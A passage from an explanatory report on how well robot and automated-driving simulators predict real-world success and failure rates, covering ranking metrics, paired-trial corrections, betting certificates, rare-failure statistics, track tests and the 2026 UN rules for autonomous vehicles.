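| Hard | 20, 15, 10% | 10, 15, 20% |

The simulator reverses the order of the policies on every task, so r is -1 within each task, and a developer who used the simulator to choose a policy would pick the worst one every time. Across all nine pairs of scores, r is still 0.96 because the simulator correctly shows which tasks are hard.

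*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports both pooled correlations and MMRV for each task. It covers four tasks and four robot training methods that use videos of people. Each method produced two policies, one trained on simulated robot demonstrations for the simulator and one trained on real demonstrations for the physical robot. The results therefore compare how each training method performs in simulation and in reality, not how the same policy performs in both.

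| Measure | Robot demonstrations only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson r | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| Pooled Spearman | 0.940 | 0.851 |
| MMRV, mug on plate | 0 | 0 |
| MMRV, stacking bowls | 0.042 | 0.171 |
| MMRV, ring on peg | 0 | 0.037 |
| MMRV, toys in box | 0.015 | 0.033 |

With human videos, the pooled r was high, at 0.894, but the MMRV for stacking was 0.171, which means that the misordered methods differed substantially on the robot. When Xiao and colleagues left out stacking, the average MMRV fell from 0.060 to 0.023, so the order within the remaining tasks was much better. The pooled r, however, fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.887, so a developer looking only at r would not have noticed that stacking was the problem.

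The results were pooled because rank statistics are unstable with only four methods per task. This concern is fair and also applies to the MMRV values, since a random ordering of four methods has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. But the pooled statistics are more stable partly because they also measure differences between tasks.

### Correcting a simulated rate with paired trials

A simulator with the wrong failure rate can still help to estimate the right one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduced a method called SureSim for this purpose. The tester draws many test conditions at random, runs the policy in simulation under all of them, and repeats a small random subset on the robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

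corrected rate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

If the policy succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated layouts, and real results are on average 10 points lower in the paired trials, the corrected rate is 80%. On average, the correction removes the simulator's bias, however large it is. With n paired trials and N further simulated ones, the remaining uncertainty is

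variance of the estimate = variance of (real − simulated)/n + variance of simulated results/N

The average result of n physical trials has a variance of (variance of real results)/n. Simulation can be added by running each of those trials in the simulator too, then adding the average difference between real and simulated results to the average of N separate simulated trials. The variance of this estimate is (variance of the difference)/n + (variance of simulated results)/N. Simulated trials take little effort to run, so N can be large enough to make the last term negligible. The simulator then helps only if the difference varies less from trial to trial than the real results do.

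Two imaginary simulators show why this is not the same as having a small bias. On the real robot, a policy puts the mug in the bin in 80 of 100 layouts. A lenient simulator passes half of the 20 layouts that fail on the robot and makes no other errors. An erratic simulator has the correct failure rate, but most of the failures it predicts are in layouts where the robot succeeds, as in the earlier mug example.

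| | Lenient simulator | Erratic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 90% | 80% |
| Bias | +10 points | 0 |
| False clearances | 10 | 16 |
| Failures only in simulation | 0 | 16 |
| Variance of real − simulated | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Standard error after correction, 100 pairs | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |

Without any simulator, the variance of the real results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and 100 physical trials give a standard error of 4.0 points. With the lenient simulator, the tester would need only about 56 paired trials for the same precision, despite the simulator's bias. The tester would need 200 paired trials with the erratic simulator, and would do better to ignore it.

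The SureSim experiments used a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. SureSim paired each physical result with an average over many simulated rollouts from slightly different positions, because a single rollout of a partly random policy is hard to predict. The scores include partial credit.

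| Experiment | Average real score | Bias | Correlation between paired results | Variance of real results | Variance of real − simulated | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | -0.06 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | -0.01 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.98 | -0.05 | -0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

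The simulator was biased by about five or six points in both the best and worst cases, but how well it predicted individual results differed. Leaving out the hardest position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict, much as leaving out a weak policy lowers r. The policy-and-task combination that remained was the most reliable of the three, and the one a developer would most likely consider for use.

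Adding simulation gives a useful but modest gain in precision. For the tomato policy, 60 physical trials alone give an interval 0.187 wide, while 60 paired trials and 700 further simulated objects give one 0.16 wide. Beyond a certain point, more simulation doesn't help, because the paired trials limit the precision of the correction.

### Agreement from trial to trial

SureSim therefore depends on a third kind of agreement, besides ranking agreement and rate agreement. Trial-level agreement means that, for a single policy, the simulated result under particular conditions predicts the real result under the same conditions. The correlation ρ between paired results measures it. The variance of the difference is

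σR² + σS² − 2ρσRσS

where σR and σS are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results. This is smaller than σR² only if ρ is greater than σS/(2σR). When real and simulated results vary equally, ρ must exceed 0.5.

A simulator that ranks policies correctly does not necessarily help estimate their success rates. Hickok's simulator ranked all five policies correctly, but the variances calculated from the paired outcomes show that it would have helped estimate the success rates of only two.

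| Policy | Bias (points) | Variance of real results | Variance of real − simulated | Would the simulator help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | +20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | slightly |
| Galaxea 0.5 | +13 | 0.25 | 0.34 | no |
| GR00T N1.7 | +31 | 0.18 | 0.35 | no |
| π0.5 | +31 | 0.15 | 0.26 | no |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | +9 | 0.13 | 0.08 | yes |

The simulator would help with the agent but not with Galaxea, even though its bias is larger for the agent. These variances are rough because each comes from 45 pairs. Averaging several simulated rollouts per layout might improve them.

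A large bias does matter when each physical trial is paired with a single simulated one and both are scored only as success or failure. A bias of size b then gives the difference between the two outcomes a variance of at least b(1 − b). If a policy fails less than half the time and the simulator's bias exceeds the failure probability, the simulator therefore cannot reduce the number of physical trials needed. For example, a simulator that is off by 3 percentage points doesn't help with a policy that fails 2% of the time, even if all its errors are in the same direction. Averaging many simulated rollouts for each physical trial, as in the SureSim experiments, avoids this limit.

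### Betting certificates

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without pairing simulated trials with physical ones. Their certificate is an interval that contains the true rate with, for example, 95% probability. To build it, they make imaginary bets against every possible value of the rate, starting with a wealth of 1. The stakes depend on the simulators' predictions, but only physical trials determine whether the bets win.

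If the value under test is a success rate of μ, each physical trial multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Chen and Weng therefore reject any value whose wealth reaches 20, and the values that remain form the certificate.

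Suppose μ is 50% and the simulators predict a success rate of 90%, with a variance of 0.09. The stake, before a limit that prevents ruin, is

λ = (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.09 + 0.4²) = 1.6

A success then multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and a failure by 0.2. Six successes in a row raise it to 34, which rules out a success rate of 50%. If the simulators had wrongly predicted 10%, the stake would be -1.6 and each success would shrink the wealth. Ruling out 50% would take longer, so the certificate would be wider but still valid.

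Chen and Weng use a bank of simulators and give more weight to those that predict the physical results well. The bank needs at least one simulator whose results have an average and variance close to the real ones. For pass-or-fail results, the average determines the variance, so that simulator only needs a failure rate close to the robot's, and it may fail under completely different conditions. SureSim can instead use a simulator with the wrong failure rate, as long as its errors are stable from trial to trial.

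The tester can also check the certificate after every trial and stop at any point without invalidating it. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if the tester keeps running trials until the result looks good.

In tests that included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, the certificates were on average 51.6% narrower than the intervals from nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. Chen and Weng do not report how many trials this saves. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a 32% narrower interval corresponds to about 54% fewer trials. But the 32% is an average over methods that include some very conservative ones, so the 54% is not comparable with SureSim's 20 to 25%.

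For the mobile arm and the four-legged robot, the gain came from better betting and had little to do with simulating robots. No matching physics simulator was available, so the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions with various averages and variances. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as much larger banks of artificial distributions, and narrowed the interval faster in the first few trials.

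*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) presents an earlier version of the idea that gives a single estimate without an interval. It takes a weighted average of the physical results, with more weight on those with larger bets. This improves on an ordinary average only if the weighting reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. The later certificate is more useful for deciding whether to deploy because it also gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

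### Whether the tests represent use

All these intervals apply to the conditions the tester drew the trials from. SureSim's guarantee assumes that the test conditions are a random sample of the conditions the robot will work in. Its experiments only approximate this, because the toy objects stand in for everything the arm might have to pick up, and the extra simulated objects come from a different collection.

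The calculations also treat trials as independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials with the same operator or set-up, or from one continuous session, may share errors. Fifty such trials can contain much less information than fifty independent ones. Hickok alternated the four learned policies so that gradual changes in the equipment would not favour one of them, but tested the agent in a later session. The overhead camera had barely moved and the lighting had changed little, so the change of session is unlikely to have had a large effect.

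A precise estimate can be badly wrong for conditions outside the test. Ide and colleagues measured a 97.8% success rate for X-VLA from standard starting positions, using 600 simulated rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the 95% interval would be only about one point either side. More rollouts from the same positions would have narrowed the interval further, but they would not have shown that the success rate fell to 22.1% when the objects moved.

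## Rare failures

Most policies in the paired trials so far fail in tens of percent of physical attempts. In one of the better results, π0.5 failed to put a marker in a cup in 8% of attempts. A household would want a robot to break a mug far less often than that, so the failure rates that matter most for approving a policy for use are lower than those researchers have compared between simulation and reality.

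No published study appears to measure a failure rate below 1% for the same policy both in simulation and in physical trials. An obvious reason is the time physical trials take. A policy that fails once in a thousand attempts needs 10,000 attempts to produce ten failures on average, and ten failures leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate. At the pace of manual testing, those attempts would take four weeks of continuous robot time.

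Research on self-driving vehicles has more reason to study rare events, but it has a similar gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Only 34 reported a safety outcome such as a collision rate. They call for new sets of paired runs that give the full table of passes and failures in both settings.

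The closest thing to rate agreement for rare events comes from a traffic simulator in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Its simulated drivers sometimes stop noticing other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. The researchers adjusted the probability of these lapses until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched five years of Michigan crash records. But this tuned match applies to human drivers, and automated cars make different mistakes, so the simulator could still be wrong about how often such cars crash.

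### Ranking metrics at low failure rates

MMRV is an average of gaps between real success rates. If every policy's real failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%, no gap exceeds 0.9 percentage points, so MMRV cannot exceed 0.009 even if the simulator reverses the order. SimFoundry's MMRV of 0.018 indicated strong agreement, but a simulator that ranked these reliable policies backwards would get a better score. The wrong ranking would matter to users because, over 10,000 uses, the best policy would fail about 10 times and the worst about 100 times.

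Mean absolute error and bias have the same weakness. For these policies, a simulator in which nothing ever failed would be off by at most one percentage point. The ratio of real to simulated failure rates is more informative because it distinguishes a simulator that is off by a tenth from one that is off by a factor of ten. However, estimating the ratio requires at least one failure both in simulation and in reality.

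Pearson and Spearman correlations have no such ceiling, but they require measured rates that differ. Suppose two policies fail 0.1% and 1% of the time, and each makes 50 physical attempts. There is a 58% chance that neither fails, which leaves them tied. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1,060 attempts per policy, or about 2,930 if the rates were 0.1% and 0.5%.

A simulator's past accuracy with weaker policies is a poor substitute for this evidence. As developers fix common failures, a larger share of the remaining failures probably comes from unusual conditions, which simulators are less likely to include.

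### Hazards missing from the simulator

Suppose policies A and B fail 0.1% and 0.5% of the time in the conditions that a simulator covers, and that the simulator gets both rates exactly right. But 2% of real use involves a hazard that the simulator lacks, such as a wet mug. If h is the share of use with the hazard, f the failure rate without it and g the failure rate with it, then

real failure rate = (1 − h)f + hg

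| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Real rate if both fail half the time with the hazard | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Real rate if A fails 80% of the time with the hazard and B 50% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

If the hazard affects both policies equally, the simulator still ranks them correctly, but A fails eleven times as often in reality as in simulation, and B three times as often. If A fails 80% of the time when the hazard is present, the simulator's ranking is also wrong. The real ranking reverses once A's failure rate with the hazard exceeds B's by more than 0.98 × 0.4/0.02 = 19.6 percentage points.

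Running more simulations would not reveal the problem, and further training in the simulator would hardly help. Because both policies fail half the time under the hazard, a version of A that never failed in simulation would still fail 1% of the time in reality.

The simulated failure rate f gives an upper limit on the real rate if someone can show that hazards missing from the simulation are rare. If those hazards occur in a fraction h of uses, the real rate is at most (1 − h)f + h, which assumes the policy fails every time it meets one. A developer aiming for a failure rate of 0.1% would therefore need evidence that the missing hazards occur in fewer than one use in a thousand, or that the policy can handle them.

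Simulators leave out many hazards that could cause rare failures. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model batteries, although a motor's maximum torque falls with the battery's voltage. A mobile robot that easily lifts a full pan after charging may be unable to lift it once the battery has drained. Simulators also commonly omit wear and temperature changes, and they represent people as simple figures with preset movements. Nishizawa and colleagues deliberately removed a known hazard by preventing simulated objects from slipping out of the gripper.

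Engineers from several driving companies described similar omissions in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. One also said that a model may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware, so the policy in the car may not exactly match the one in the simulator.

Correcting the simulated rate with paired trials, as in SureSim, helps only if the hazard occurs in those trials. A hazard that affects 2% of use has a 30% chance of never occurring in 60 randomly chosen trials.

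### Harmful and harmless failures

Two policies can have the same failure rate but do very different amounts of harm. Suppose both fail in 1% of attempts. The first runs out of time in 0.9% of attempts and breaks a glass in 0.1%, while the second does each in 0.5%. The second policy breaks five times as many glasses, but a comparison of success rates would treat them as equal. Severe failures are also usually rarer than failures overall, so they take more trials to measure.

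A simulator may also get the total failure rate roughly right while underestimating severe failures. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steer a car along a track, using a 1:16 scale electric car and a simulated copy. They disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, and separated mild failures, in which the car left the track but recovered and completed the lap, from severe ones, in which it did not recover.

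| Network and setting | Mild failures | Severe failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulated | 16 of 95 | 41 of 95 | 60% |
| DAVE-2, physical | 9 of 95 | 57 of 95 | 69% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 17 of 95 | 46 of 95 | 66% |
| Chauffeur, physical | 2 of 95 | 66 of 95 | 72% |
| Epoch, simulated | 12 of 95 | 65 of 95 | 81% |
| Epoch, physical | 4 of 95 | 68 of 95 | 76% |

The three networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on the physical car, and each network's total failure rate differed by at most 9 percentage points between the two. But Chauffeur's severe failure rate was 21 points higher on the physical car (69%) than in simulation (48%). Epoch failed less often on the physical car than in simulation, but its severe failures were slightly more common there. Each network had one version trained on simulated driving and another trained on physical driving, so some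 of the differences may come from training.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failure-free trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions are a random sample of those in real use.

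At the pace of manual testing, 3,000 trials would take over eight days of continuous robot time and 120 hours of human work. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials. The policy also has to fail much less often than the 0.1% limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, while one that fails 0.01% of the time has a 74% chance.

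Small tests can give very little information about rare failures. After 25 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%, and after 50 it could be nearly 6%.

The number of trials needed also depends on the statistical method. Chen and Weng describe several ways to calculate such limits, including Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1 but does not account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. Establishing the 0.1% limit with this method would take about 1.8 million trials with no failures.

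Chen and Weng's own simulator-guided betting method cannot establish the limit in fewer trials than the rule of three. When the method tests a possible failure rate of μ, the largest permitted stake multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − μ) after each success. After n successes, the wealth is therefore at most

1/(1 − μ)ⁿ

The method rejects μ when the wealth reaches 20, which happens when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 1/20, or 5%. This is the same condition as in the rule of three, so even perfect simulators would not reduce the number of trials below 3,000.

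Cars require far more testing. *TeraSim* (2025) gives the average human driver's crash rate as 1.86 per million miles. By the rule of three, an automated car would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its rate is no higher. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that showing the same for deaths would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

Because failures are rare, some researchers measure how close a vehicle comes to one. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real episodes at intersections with simulated copies and compared the car's closest distance to another vehicle. With 781 more simulated episodes, the estimate of the average distance was as precise as one from 807 real episodes alone. Every episode provides a distance, even without a crash, so estimating the average distance takes much less data than estimating a crash rate. But crashes depend on the smallest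 distances, so two driving systems with the same average distance may crash at very different rates.

### Driving scenarios repeated on a track

A few teams have repeated simulated driving scenarios with physical vehicles. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted. They counted a case as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

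About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat at a test site in California, with a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been clearly safe. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and the 23 runs took roughly another half day.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
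|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases. Five of the eight runs it predicted would be unsafe were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Only one run it predicted would be safe was unsafe, and that case was close to simulated failures. In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy in reality, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

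In five track runs of the same case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. One likely reason is that a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so some of the mismatches may have come from the track equipment.

False clearances were more common in Stocco and colleagues' trials. Of 86 disturbed laps that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car, 21 of them severely. A simulated success was still useful evidence, because 72% of all physical laps with these disturbances failed.

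The simulator overestimated failures under some disturbances and underestimated them under others. With blur, fog and similar effects, the physical car failed slightly more often than the simulated one. Adversarial attacks add a pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way. Under these attacks, 32 of 36 simulated laps failed, compared with 22 of 36 physical laps. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps under attack and in none of the physical ones. A single correction factor for this simulator would therefore make some of its estimates worse.

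Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They measured each network's uncertainty during its simulated laps by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and recording how much its steering varied. Of the 42 successful laps with high uncertainty, 21 failed on the physical car, compared with four of the other 44. The measure would help testers decide which laps to repeat first, but a 9% failure rate among the laps they would skip is far too high for clearing a car.

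### Failures that occur in different conditions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found fairly similar total failure rates in simulation and reality, but the failures occurred in different conditions. The team tested two driving systems on a small physical car. One was a neural network that steers from camera images, and the other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a distance sensor and plans a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

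| System and scenario | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

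Overall, 5 of 29 simulated runs and 7 of 29 real runs failed, but no row had failures in both settings. Simulation also gave the wrong ranking of the two systems when there were obstacles near a bend. The numbers are small, and only the difference for the camera network near the bend is clearly too large to be due to chance.

A further test explained why the modular system's real failures did not appear in simulation. When the team gave the system the obstacles' true positions instead of the sensor's readings, it completed all eight real runs. The failures came from errors in detecting obstacles, and the simulated sensor's readings were too clean to cause those errors.

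The team also tried mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to the physical car's sensor readings. With this method, the number of failures matched reality in all six rows. Mixed reality could make dangerous tests safer, since the car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage. But it still needs a physical car running in real time, so it does little to reduce the thousands of trials needed to measure a low failure rate.

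### Why selected scenarios don't give a failure rate

On the track in California, 6 of the 23 runs (26%) were unsafe. The team chose many of the cases for their danger, so 26% is not an estimate of how often the car would endanger pedestrians in general, or even those who hesitate.

Weighting the results by how common each kind of case was in simulation does not solve the problem. About 2% of simulated cases were unsafe and 98% were safe, which would give

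0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 = 7.8%

More than four fifths of this estimate comes from the single false clearance. If the calculation used only the five runs of clearly safe cases, none of which was unsafe on the track, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. The team also drew the pedestrian's timing evenly from ranges it chose, and real pedestrians may hesitate in these ways much more or less often.

The same problem affects searches for failures in robot simulators, including the Gemini team's search for unsafe behaviour in generated videos. Kim concentrated simulated attempts near the boundary between success and failure, an efficient way to find weaknesses. Kim suggests that conditions that cause failure in simulation tend to cause it in reality too, although the exact thresholds may differ. Kim also says the boundaries still need physical validation.

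Tests of selected conditions can help estimate an overall failure rate if the tester knows how common those conditions are. In the example with the missing hazard, suppose a developer learns that 2% of use involves wet mugs and runs 100 physical trials with them. If policy A fails in half, the hazard adds 0.02 × 50% = 1 percentage point to its overall failure rate, with a standard error of only 0.1 points. Ordinary random trials would need about 10,900 attempts to measure A's overall failure rate that precisely. The simulator could supply the rate for the other 98% of use, where a twofold error would change the total by only 0.1 points. This method saves a lot of testing, but only for hazards that someone has identified.

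*TeraSim* avoids selection by simulating ordinary traffic. It estimated that the planning software of Autoware, another open-source driving system, would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received the true positions of surrounding objects and states of traffic lights, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to see something, the same kind of failure that the modular system's simulator missed.

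### What the rules on automated driving require

Regulators have begun to set conditions for evidence from simulation. On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

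Simulation is one part of the required evidence. A summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety management system, and monitoring after vehicles enter service. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

The regulations do not set one failure rate that every vehicle must meet. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the draft as favouring the safety case over a single performance threshold. Minutes of a UN meeting in March, published by GlobalAutoRegs, record that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This flexibility is reasonable because rare failures are hard to measure before deployment, but it leaves manufacturers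 and assessors to decide how much weight to give a simulated failure rate.

Earlier UN guidelines on testing automated driving were more specific about the comparison with reality. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, they recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. A manufacturer that validated its simulator only in dry weather would therefore need to justify relying on it in rain, which a good ranking of several driving systems would not do.

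Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also requires physical checks of simulated results. Its virtual-testing procedure lets the simulated car receive perfect information about its surroundings. This is acceptable for the procedure's limited purpose, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that passing does not show that a car's perception is reliable.

China, which helped draft the global regulation, is preparing its own mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The UN regulations cover only road vehicles, so they set no credibility criteria for simulators used to test kitchen robots.
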